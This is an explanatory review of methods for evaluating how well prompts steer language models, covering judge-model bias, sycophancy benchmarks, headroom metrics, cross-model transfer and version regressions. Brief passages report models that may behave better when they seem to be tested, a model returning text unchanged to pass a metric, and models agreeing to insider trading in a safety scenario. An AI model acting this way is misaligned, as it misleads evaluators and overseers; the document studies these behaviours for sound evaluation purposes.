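Programmatic checks suit explicit rules because they always give the same reply the same score and anyone can inspect the code. But they apply rules literally, so a reply can pass without doing what was asked. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) used formulas to score how well models rewrote a text as instructed, for example to make it harder to read but no more formal. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B returned the original text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which avoided unwanted changes but also made none of the requested ones. Similarly, a tutor that never replied would pass a check for not giving away the answer.

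When fidelity is scored by a model's actions, the score depends on which actions the researcher counts. Gloaguen and colleagues' coding agents used a tool when the file they were given mentioned it, but they solved hardly any more tasks. The same runs would therefore score well on tool use and poorly on improvement in tasks solved.

### Answers that change with the format

Multiple-choice tests are popular because they are easy to score, but the option a model picks may not match what it writes when it has no options. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning of this in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They edited the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat to make it more corrigible, meaning willing to let people change it. They then asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. The model chose yes when given two lettered options,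 but without them it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

This is one pair of replies from an old model, so it shows that the two formats can give conflicting results but not how often they do. The pipeline that Pres and colleagues proposed instead is only a partial remedy, because it measures the probability the model assigns to replies that GPT-4 wrote in advance, and the model still doesn't write its own answers.

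Later studies found a similar gap with questionnaires. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used prompts to give models an agreeable persona. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable (a coefficient of 3.95, p < 0.001). But their sycophancy, measured by whether they changed their answer to a moral dilemma after receiving a conflicting opinion, did not detectably change (0.03, p = 0.67). Scoring the prompt only by the models' descriptions of themselves would therefore have made it look successful.

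Broad personality questionnaires predict specific actions poorly in people too, so the questions may be at fault. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore also asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions and related attitudes predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 excluding a test of implicit bias. The broad questionnaire predicted almost nothing. Correlations varied by model, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

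When self-reports and behaviour were measured in separate conversations, the link between them disappeared for sycophancy, and persona prompts did not restore it. The prompts made the models' self-descriptions more consistent but did not make their behaviour match. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a 2026 study that built its test scenarios from the questionnaire's statements, also found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly.

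Kocielnik and colleagues noticed that after models answered questions about a policy, such as playing a card game cautiously, they tended to adopt it without being told to. A steering prompt might have a similar side effect by making a test easier to recognize. For example, a system prompt that forbids giving away answers, followed immediately by a student begging for one, looks like a test of that rule. If the model behaves better when it appears to be tested, its score will be higher than it would be with real students. The company can check for this by scoring both staged and ordinary sessions with the same prompt.

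### Steady self-descriptions and fading behaviour

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared self-reports with ratings by others on matching scales. Five models played students with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. In the first experiment, each model wrote an account of a school day and then filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three judge models, which saw the account but not the persona prompt, filled in the observer's version. Both versions are scored from 0 to 36. In a default condition, the prompt was only "You are a student."

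| Persona | Average self-report | Average rating by judges |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2 | 4.4 |
| Low | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Moderate | 18.0 | 16.6 |
| High | 30.2 | 21.1 |

The models described themselves in almost the same way with the moderate persona as without it, but the persona raised the judges' ratings by 12 points. The low persona lowered the self-report score by 16 points and the judges' ratings by less than 3. The writing task mentioned ADHD in the persona arms but not in the default arm, so the task may account for some of these differences.

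The second experiment followed the persona through nine turns of conversation with a friend who asked neutral questions. With the high persona, the self-report rose by 0.1 points between the first and last checkpoints, while the judges' rating fell by 4.0. With the moderate persona, the self-report fell by 0.3 and the judges' rating by 2.8. The models filled in the questionnaire on a separate copy of the conversation, so their answers could not serve as a reminder of the role later. *Stable Personas* (2026), an earlier study by the same group, used seven models and twice as many turns. With the high persona, it found that the self-report rose by 0.2 and the judges' rating fell by 3.5.

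In another arm, a script replaced the friend and asked about a lecture, group work and homework, with two follow-up questions on each. With the script, the judges' rating for the high persona fell by only 0.1 points. Leins and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that free conversation wanders away from the situations in which a persona would show. This result supports that explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because the script may also have reminded the model of its role. A steadier score also doesn't necessarily mean a better simulation, because repeated questions about concentration will draw answers about concentration whether or not a real student would have mentioned it.

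### Holding steadily to the wrong role

A persona can be stable without being faithful. For example, a model prompted to be a tutor who gives patient hints may instead act as a stern examiner from the first exchange to the last.

A model can have high fidelity to a bad prompt. It could follow every rule while the hints the company prescribed confuse most fourteen-year-olds. The specification would then lack validity, meaning that it fails to describe what it is supposed to describe, in this case good tutoring. To find this out, the company has to look outside the prompt, at what students learn or what experienced teachers think of the sessions.

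Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues say they measured stability, not whether their personas resemble people with ADHD. They cite interviews in which teachers complained that simulated students all used similarly complex language. A judge using an ADHD questionnaire would not penalise that, because the questionnaire has no item for it.

### What a judge's mistakes do to a comparison

Open conversation is usually too varied for a program to score and too plentiful for people to read, so most steering studies rely on judge models. A judge that makes mistakes can still give a fair comparison if it makes them equally in every arm. Let p be the true share of sessions in which the tutor gives away the answer, h the share of those sessions that the judge catches, and f the share of the other sessions that it wrongly flags. Then

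measured rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f.

If h and f are the same in both arms, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (h − f). With h at 80% and f at 10%, a true fall from 40% to 10% is measured as a fall from 38% to 17%, which is smaller but in the same direction.

The judge can create a false difference between arms if its error rates vary from one arm to another. Suppose the role prompt makes the tutor warm and chatty without changing how often it gives away answers, and the judge misses more of the answers among the friendly phrases. If h drops to 60% in that arm while p stays at 40%, the measured rate falls from 38% to 30%. The company would report an eight-point improvement that never happened, and running more sessions would make it look more certain. The remedy is to have people score a sample of sessions from each arm and calculate h and f separately for each arm.

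Changing the judge's prompt between arms would also create false differences. Ahmad and Ahmed J. (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had a judge model accept or reject answers to questions about videos, guided by a few worked examples. They kept the answers the same and varied only the balance of examples. When most examples were acceptances, the acceptance rate rose by about 30 percentage points on one set of questions and 20 on another. Examples weighted towards rejection caused no comparable fall. Few prompts have a true effect that large, so a researcher should finalize the judge's instructions before the experiment and balance any examples in them.

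### Keeping the judge blind

Judges should not know which arm a reply came from, because a label can change the score by itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose elements for a story and then rate one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Choices labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.9 and those labelled as another model's averaged 4.5, regardless of who had made them. Without labels, the models did not favour their own work once the researchers had corrected for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The label "improved prompt" could plausibly have a similar effect in a steering study.

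Seeing an earlier score can also bias a judge. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to rate 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. Some requests included a note that described the answer as a revision and gave a low earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random. The note lowered the average rating in seven models, including by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. For numerical ratings, the researchers tested a warning to disregard the note in only one model and task, where it did not reduce the overall effect.

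Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as anchoring, a pull towards a number seen earlier. But changing the number made little difference in the cases they examined closely, so the judges may have reacted mainly to the statement that someone had already rated the answer poorly. Either way, a judge that scores the last ten exchanges of a session should not see the ratings of the first ten. The effect was weakest for code and stronger for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, which is a reason to ask judges about specific, checkable behaviour where possible.

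Blinding is awkward in tests of fidelity because the judge needs to know what the prompt asked for. The solution is to give the judge the same specification for every arm, including the one with no prompt, and to remove any reminders from the transcript. Even then, the style of the replies may reveal the arm, as it could when Dubois and colleagues' models began by repeating a question.

### When judges agree with each other but not with people

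Researchers often use several judges and report how well they agree. Agreement is reassuring only if the judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. By the same design effect that applies to repeated questions, the ten judges are worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, a significant difference stopped being significant when they took the shared errors into account. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a higher correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

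Adding judges can't remove a mistake they all make. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judge models and two clinicians assessed whether 50 answers were suitably uncertain. Compared with the stricter clinician, GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 answers and too strict on one, and the other three judges also tended to be too lenient. Compared with the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too lenient. The size of a judge's bias therefore depends partly on which clinician the researcher treats as correct.

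Human disagreement also limits how closely any judge can match human scores. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three judge models with three human annotators. On comprehensiveness, the judges' agreement with each other was 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the humans' was 0.09. Each judge's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the judges share a pattern of their own instead of tracking human judgment. That may be true, but the human average was very noisy. If 0.09 is the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even an ideal judge would correlate with it at no more than √0.23, or about 0.48. Researchers should check that people can apply the scale consistently before they attribute low correlations to the judge.

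How well a judge model can replace human raters also depends on the trait. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and judge models rated the same 300 replies. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but 0.14 for deference. If deference in that study resembles sycophancy, judge scores are least dependable for one of the behaviours that steering prompts most often target.

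An easy sample can make a judge model look more accurate than it is. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had five psychologists rate 20 accounts of a working day, and the agreement between their average rating and the judge models' was 0.95. But the personas ranged from almost no symptoms to many, and those extremes are much easier to tell apart than a four-point decline is to notice. None of the 20 accounts came from a conversation. The group's two papers also report identical figures for this check, although two of the three judge models had changed, so the second paper probably reuses the first paper's result. A validation for a drift study should include early and late segments of the same conversations.

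### Correcting and scoring with one instrument

A score loses much of its value as evidence once the method under test has used it. In Leins and colleagues' most successful arm, the correcting model and the judges worked from the same 18 symptoms. The problem can also arise without a judge. Chang and colleagues generated up to 128 rewrites of a text, kept the one with the lowest error by their formulas, and reported its error by the same formulas. This shows that the model can produce text that scores well, but it is weaker evidence that readers would agree with the score. Their formula for reading difficulty depends on word and sentence length, so a rewrite can score as more difficult because its sentences are clumsy and long.

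The tutoring company can avoid this with little extra work. If a program detects leaked answers and triggers reminders, teachers who have not seen the program's output should score the sessions. If the company uses a questionnaire, it could use half of the items to guide corrections and the other half to measure the result. Using a different judge model with the same items helps less, because the corrections would still target the items used for scoring.

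### Scoring what the prompt was not meant to change

A prompt can achieve its aim and damage something else. Chang and colleagues measure this by giving each text a position in a space with one dimension for each quality, scaled from 0 to 1. If z₀ is the original text, z* the requested result and ẑ the actual result, the steering error is the distance between z* and ẑ. They divide it into two parts:

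miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance from z₀ to z*

orthogonality = error at right angles to that direction / distance from z₀ to ẑ.

Miscalibration means changing the right quality by the wrong amount, and orthogonality measures side effects. Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both reading difficulty and formality, and a user wants difficulty raised to 0.7 with no change in formality. The model produces a text that scores 0.6 for both. Difficulty rose by 0.1 less than the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Formality rose by 0.3, and the text moved a straight-line distance of 0.42 across the two scores, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71.

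That example is close to what Chang and colleagues found. They gave models 2,048 rewriting requests about reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The best median orthogonality was 0.718, from Llama-3.3-70B. More detailed prompts helped Llama-3.1-8B change the requested qualities by the right amount, in one case reducing its median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but large side effects remained. Scoring only the requested quality would have shown a plain improvement. The models date from 2025 or earlier and each request was a single turn, so the problem may be larger or smaller for current models in conversation.

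Replies also need a separate score for general quality, because a broken reply can pass a test of the target behaviour. Repetitive nonsense, for example, contains no flattery, so it would pass a test that checks only for sycophancy.

Some researchers combine the separate scores with a harmonic mean, as the *AXBENCH* comparison of prompting with internal steering did. Suppose one tutor prompt scores 80 for holding back answers, 80 for correct mathematics and 80 for clarity, while another scores 100, 100 and 40. The ordinary average is 80 for both, but the harmonic mean is 80 for the first and about 67 for the second, because higher scores elsewhere don't fully offset the low score for clarity. Researchers should calculate the harmonic mean for each reply before averaging across replies. If half of the replies are clear but give away the answer, and the other half are unintelligible but don't,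 the average scores for clarity and for holding back answers are both 50%. Their harmonic mean is also 50%, even though no reply did both. Calculating it for each reply first gives zero. Readers still need the separate scores because they can't tell from a combined 67 what went wrong.

An average score leaves out any side effect that nobody measured. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested whether making a model less sycophantic also makes it refuse more harmful requests. They trained three Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic answers and changed the activations during training to limit how much sycophancy the models learned. In the smallest model, this lowered sycophancy by 43.0 percentage points compared with ordinary training on the same answers, but it also lowered refusals of harmful requests by 7.1 points. In the largest, sycophancy fell by 53.5 points and refusals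 rose by 1.7 points, or five requests out of 296.

The result was better when the user added pressure, such as praise or disappointment. Under pressure, selected versions of all three models refused more often than after ordinary training, by 26.4 points in the largest. Wang and colleagues changed the models' training, not their prompts, so these figures do not carry over to steering prompts. But the assumption they tested is just as easy to make about steering prompts. If the company's role prompt makes the tutor firmer about withholding answers, the company cannot tell from the tutor's score for hints how it now responds to a student who mentions being bullied. The company will have to write separate test sessions for that.

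## How can control by prompts be compared across models?

Suppose the tutoring company runs its role prompt on two commercial models. With the prompt, Model A holds back the answer in 90% of sessions and Model B in 80%. Without it, Model A holds back the answer in 85% of sessions and Model B in only 40%. The prompt adds 5 points to Model A and 40 to Model B, so Model A may not be the easier model to steer, even though it is the better tutor with this prompt.

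Each model therefore needs its own baseline. Even then, the raw change, S(prompt) − S(no prompt), favours models that start badly, because they have more headroom. The alternative is to divide the change by the headroom:

share of headroom = [S(prompt) − S(no prompt)] / [S(best possible) − S(no prompt)].

Model A gains 5 of a possible 15 points, or 33%, and Model B gains 40 of 60, or 67%. Model B is ahead on both measures here, but the two measures can rank the models differently. If the prompt had raised Model A to 97%, it would have gained 12 of its 15 points, or 80%, even though its raw change would have been less than a third of Model B's. When the score counts failures, the best possible score is zero, so the headroom is the failure rate without the prompt.

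### Eight models and an insistent user

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to a user who wants them to agree. For example, a frustrated team lead might want a complaint saying that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, though there is no evidence of this. Another language model plays the user, following a plan but reacting to what the assistant writes. Each conversation has five user messages and five replies.

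A judge model scores the conversation from 1 to 4 for sycophancy and, separately, for "calibrated validation". A model fails on sycophancy if it gives in without new evidence or flatters the user. It fails on validation if it ignores or distorts what the user has shared, or overrides the user's own choices. Any score of 2 or more counts as a failure. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 target sycophancy and 110 target validation.

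Pulipaka and colleagues ran the scenarios with different system prompts. The baseline prompt is about 2,000 words long and describes a warm, witty "AI friend" who validates feelings but avoids sycophantic flattery. It resembles a product's default prompt, so the headroom is what remains under those instructions, not the headroom of an unprompted model. The factual prompt asks for accuracy in a neutral tone, tells the model to hold its position unless new evidence arrives, and allows little more than noting a reported feeling. The "optimal" prompt keeps the rules about evidence and pressure but adds proportionate warmth and tells the model to recognise what the user discloses.

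They tested the optimal prompt on four models. The table shows how often each was sycophantic.

| Model | Baseline prompt | Optimal prompt | Fall in points | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% | 39.5 | 61% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% | 26.9 | 49% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% | 23.6 | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% | 19.2 | 70% |

Gemini improved by the most points and Astra by the largest proportion of its baseline. GLM came second in points but last in proportion. The models rank in the same order by points as by baseline, as one would expect if a prompt removes roughly similar shares of very different totals.

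The comparison between Gemini and Astra is more reliable for raw change than for the share of failures removed. The 20-point gap in raw change is far larger than chance would produce. The nine-point gap in shares could easily be noise, since the 95% intervals are about 53% to 68% for Gemini and 57% to 79% for Astra if the runs are treated as independent. Dividing by a small baseline makes the share less precise. In an extreme case, the optimal prompt removed 100% of Astra's failures in validation, where there had been only one failure in 110 conversations.

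How the test was built also affects the baselines. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidates for each scenario, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one of them, they kept that one. This made the scenarios harder for DeepSeek than a neutral selection would have, which raises its baseline relative to the other models'. The optimal prompt also had an advantage, because they tuned it by hand on the rubric that scored it. They present it as an example of what targeted prompting can achieve on this test.

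### What the factual prompt cost

All eight models received the factual prompt. Sycophancy fell in every one, but validation failures rose in every one as well.

| Model | Sycophancy: baseline → factual | Fall in points | Share of headroom | Validation failures: baseline → factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% → 7.4% | 57.0 | 89% | 5.5% → 41.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7% → 22.3% | 37.4 | 63% | 4.5% → 9.1% |
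| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% → 16.2% | 38.9 | 71% | 5.5% → 8.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% → 7.2% | 46.6 | 87% | 0.9% → 25.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% → 7.3% | 41.9 | 85% | 1.8% → 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% → 7.4% | 34.9 | 83% | 5.5% → 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% → 3.1% | 24.3 | 89% | 0.9% → 15.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% → 0.8% | 25.4 | 97% | 26.4% → 40.0% |

On sycophancy alone, the factual prompt beats the optimal one by 5 to 18 points on all four models that received both. But none of those models failed on validation in more than two of the 110 conversations with the optimal prompt, while Gemini failed in 46 with the factual prompt. About half of the validation failures were severe, scoring 3 or 4, whereas nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild.

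The increase in validation failures was statistically significant for Gemini, Sol, Astra, Fable and Grok. When Pulipaka and colleagues scored validation in all 500 conversations, the increase was significant for every model except Kimi. The increase may also be larger than these tests measured. In a smaller test with the factual prompt, replacing the simulated user with a stronger model raised GLM's validation failures from 10% to 31% and DeepSeek's from 17% to 42%, while sycophancy under the baseline prompt hardly changed.

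### An index that divides by the full range

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues at IBM Research made an earlier attempt to put models on a common scale in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024). They asked six small models whether they would say certain statements, such as one about enjoying arguments. The yes-or-no answers gave each model a base profile, a distribution showing how strongly it leans towards a trait without steering. The researchers then added one or more statements expressing the trait or its opposite to the system prompt as principles, and asked again.

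Their steerability index for the positive direction is

γ⁺ = [W(base, max⁺) − W(steered, max⁺)] / W(max⁺, max⁻).

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. max⁺ is the profile of a model that always answers in favour of the trait, and max⁻ is the profile of one that always answers against it. The index for the negative direction swaps these two profiles.

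Miehling and colleagues describe the index as relative to the room a model has to move, but the formula divides by the full range. Suppose each profile is a single number from 0 to 1. A model that moves from 0.8 to 0.95 has an index of 0.15, although it covered 75% of the room it had. A model that moves from 0.3 to 0.6 has an index of 0.30 but covered 43%. The index therefore measures raw change, so a model that already has the trait can't score highly on it.

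Models were generally easier to steer away from a trait than towards it. With one steering statement, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.22 towards the trait and 0.56 away from it. Some of this difference may reflect how the model behaved before steering.

Adding the sizes of the two indices avoids the problem because the baseline cancels out. The sum is the distance between the model's positively and negatively steered profiles as a share of the full range. It is 0.78 for Llama 3 8B and 0.21 for Granite 7B, a difference that headroom can't explain. The comparison covers only yes-or-no answers from 2024 models.

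### The same instruction at three levels of detail

A model's rank can also depend on how specific the target is. Xu and colleagues tested three models on targets at three levels: what to express, how to express it, and the exact words to use. For redundancy, for example, the broad instruction is to repeat things, the middle one is to paraphrase each point immediately, and the narrow one is to include "(i.e.,". Each level had eight targets in each of three domains, with 30 test questions per target.

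Averaged over domains, prompting worked about equally well at all three levels, while methods that edit activations did much worse on exact wording. On Gemma, the combined score of the best activation method fell from 2.94 out of 4 at the broadest level to 1.72 at the narrowest. The prompting average has an exception among the narrowest language targets. The table shows how well each model followed them, again out of 4.

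| Model | No prompt | Instruction | Instruction with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.14 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 3.00 | 2.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 1.89 | 2.86 |

With the instruction alone, Llama used 46% of its headroom and the other two models used at least 70%. With three examples, the models used nearly equal shares. A test that used only the instruction would have ranked Llama as much harder to steer, but the difficulty was specific to Llama with that prompt. There were only eight targets, so Llama's lower result could be due entirely to two or three targets on which the instruction had no effect.

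Models may also differ in how well they follow an instruction when the user works against it. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) includes 239 hand-written cases in which the user's message either fits the system prompt or conflicts with it, and 504 in which examples of unrelated tasks are meant to distract the model. Comparing models requires both the fitting and the conflicting cases. If a model violates the system prompt even when the user's message fits it, its failures under conflict aren't good evidence that it gives in to users.

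### When the prompt and the model interact

A prompt-by-model interaction means that a prompt's effect depends on the model. For Models A and B, its size is

[S_A(prompt) − S_A(no prompt)] − [S_B(prompt) − S_B(no prompt)].

Whether one model appears more responsive to a prompt than another depends on the scale. Under the factual prompt, Gemini's sycophancy fell by 57.0 points and Astra's by 24.3, an interaction of 32.7 points. As a share of the room each had to fall, both fell by 89%, so there was no interaction. Researchers need to choose the scale before they claim that one model is more responsive. But if one prompt is better for Model A and another for Model B, no change of scale can remove the interaction.

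Pulipaka and colleagues also ran two shorter accuracy prompts on 200 of their scenarios. One had three sentences, and the other, written by Claude Opus 5.5, explicitly allowed some warmth. Each cell gives the percentage of sycophancy failures, then the percentage of validation failures.

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 2,000 words | 75 / 6 | 45 / 6 | 29 / 28 | 56 / 1 |
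| Factual, 1,559 words | 10 / 39 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 38 | 10 / 26 |
| Three sentences, 60 words | 24 / 40 | 18 / 13 | 5 / 50 | 31 / 27 |
| Warmer, 164 words | 14 / 32 | 21 / 6 | 7 / 28 | 25 / 16 |

The 60 words achieved 77% to 83% of the factual prompt's reduction in sycophancy on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but only 54% on Sol. Allowing warmth eliminated the drop in validation scores for Grok but left most of it for Gemini. DeepSeek's validation score did not change significantly with any of the prompts. A developer who tested only one model could therefore be misled, concluding from DeepSeek that accuracy prompts do not lower validation or from Gemini that the drop is unavoidable.

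The two short prompts replaced the entire baseline prompt, so they also removed the friendly persona. A condition with no system prompt would show how much of the improvement came from removing the persona.

Interactions of this kind are common in steering studies. MetaGlyph's if-then symbol worked almost perfectly for one model and never for another, and the plain instruction against sycophancy in *SWAY* made one model more sycophantic. But they don't always change the overall results. In *MÖVE* (2026), a test of 15 models on German public-sector tasks, rewording the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, compared with a gap of 0.242 between the best and worst models. Mid-ranked models changed places because their scores were close, but the strong and weak models stayed apart. *PersistBench* (2026) replaced a general system prompt in the style of ChatGPT with ones in the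 style of Claude and Gemini and found no consistent effect on the failures it measures. None of those prompts was written to prevent the failures, so the result doesn't show that a targeted prompt wouldn't work.

### Two hundred wordings of a published safety prompt

Comparisons between models can also depend on the wording of the test. In a study posted on an AI safety forum, researchers took a scenario published in 2024 that pressures a model to trade shares on inside information, which it should refuse to do. They wrote 200 versions with the same meaning, 50 each that were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. They gave each model the original and every new version 100 times. They found four patterns in how often the models went along with the trade.

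| Pattern | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | Claude Sonnet 4 | No violations with any wording |
| Depends on length | Llama 2 | Violations rose as the prompt approached the original's length, and stayed high for longer versions |
| Fails near the original | Claude Haiku 3 | Violations peaked at about the original's length and fell for much shorter or longer versions |
| Changes abruptly | Llama 3 and Qwen 3 | Llama 3 had over 85% violations on the original and 1% on shorter versions; Qwen 3 rose from 0% on much shorter versions to about 30% on slightly shorter ones |

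Llama 3 would look far more dangerous than Claude Sonnet 4 if only the published wording were used, but the two would be almost indistinguishable with one of the short versions.

The researchers suspect that newer models were trained on the published prompt and developed a blind spot around it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it included no comparable model trained without the prompt. Unpublished versions of similar length also raised the violation rates of Qwen 3 and Llama 3, which memory of the exact text can't easily explain. Much shorter versions may also lose some of the detail that makes the trade tempting, even if they keep the general meaning. The tutoring company faces the same risk if it tests every model with a single scripted student who begs for answers.

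### One fixed prompt, or one tuned for each model?

If the company has revised its role prompt for a year on Model A, running the same text on Model B shows what would happen if the company switched models and left the prompt alone. That is useful to know, but it isn't a neutral comparison, because it doesn't measure how well Model B could follow a prompt written for it.

Prompts tuned for one model usually lose some of their benefit on another. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) had four models turn their own reasoning into advice for later tasks. A model gained 3.5 points on average from its own advice and 1.3 from another model's. On two of the four kinds of task, other models' advice slightly lowered the average score. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) searched for system prompts that make creative writing more varied. Prompts found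 on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave Qwen3-1.7B 64% to 67% of the gain in variety it got from its own prompts.

A prompt tuned on one model can also fail completely on another, or do better than expected. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), system prompts tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a test of logical inference. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut down the worked examples in prompts and found that the short versions usually worked on other models too, but one produced by Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five other models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried 49 transfers between models, of which 31 raised average accuracy, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. One prompt tuned on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%. Most of this evidence is about accuracy,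 so it is a weaker guide to whether a tutor's manner would transfer.

Tuning a prompt for each model can change which model ranks first. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that model rankings with default prompts correlated only weakly with rankings with tuned prompts (below 0.5 on average, where 1 means identical order). *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared six models with several prompting methods. Using each model's best method raised accuracy by 6% on average and changed the ranking on five of seven tests.

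Comparing how well prompts control different models is fair only if each model gets the same amount of tuning of its prompts and a final test on new problems. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while leaving the others on their defaults was enough to move it up the ranking.

### Why a few models can't stand for all of them

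If a prompt works on every one of k models, the data are still compatible with its failing on some others. Assuming that the k models are a random sample, the 95% lower limit for the share of all models on which it works is

0.05^(1/k).

The limit is 47% for four models and 69% for eight. Reaching 95% would take 59 successes without a failure. Real samples provide weaker evidence than the formula assumes, because researchers choose models that are popular, cheap or easy to run, and models from one developer often share training methods. The drop in sycophancy under the factual prompt in all eight models is therefore strong evidence that the prompt works on those models, and makes it reasonable to expect the same of similar ones.

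*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) acknowledges that its draft generalised too early. It measured how added texts changed one structural score. On two models, all 18 groups of text lowered the score, and the draft described the effect as "unidirectional, without exception". Tests on seven more models found two counterexamples. The paper also cites a 2022 result in which the ranking of prompts on a small GPT model had a correlation of just 0.05 with their ranking on a much larger one.

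More runs on the same models can't show how much a result depends on the choice of model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more questions, wordings and repeats reduces random variation but not the effect of a fixed choice such as the model. It recommends reporting how much the result changes with that choice. For steering prompts, this means giving the baseline, prompted score and interval for each model.

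### Retesting after a version change

When comparing control by prompts, a new version of a model counts as a different model. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 and checked whether the replies met a list of requirements. The score for a requirement usually stayed stable or improved after an update, but it got worse in 22.9% of cases. After one minor GPT-4o update, replies were 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

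Large losses were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't mention. A model may meet such a requirement by default, but the next version may have a different default. If the company shortens the prompt by deleting a rule that the tutor follows without being told, a model update could later break that behaviour.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a company whose search product passed all its tests on GPT-4-32k. With the same prompts, it passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The company had refined those prompts until the old model passed everything, so a small drop on any other model was likely even if the new ones were no worse overall. The number of regressions after a model change also depends on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which had models judge search results, one standard prompt led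 to far more regressions than another in nearly every model family. Returning to an older model version could cause more regressions than the upgrade had.

A single changed result doesn't prove that a model was updated. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the provider had made an unannounced change. But in a small manual check, ordinary variation between runs could produce the same result.

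*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends rerunning the tests after any update. The tutoring company should rerun the baseline as well as the prompted arm. Suppose the old version held back the answer in 40% of sessions without the role prompt and 80% with it, while the new version does so in 75% without it and 85% with it. The prompted score has risen, but the prompt's effect has fallen from 40 points to 10, and the share of headroom it gains has fallen from 67% to 40%. Without the new baseline, the company would credit the role prompt with an improvement that came from the model.
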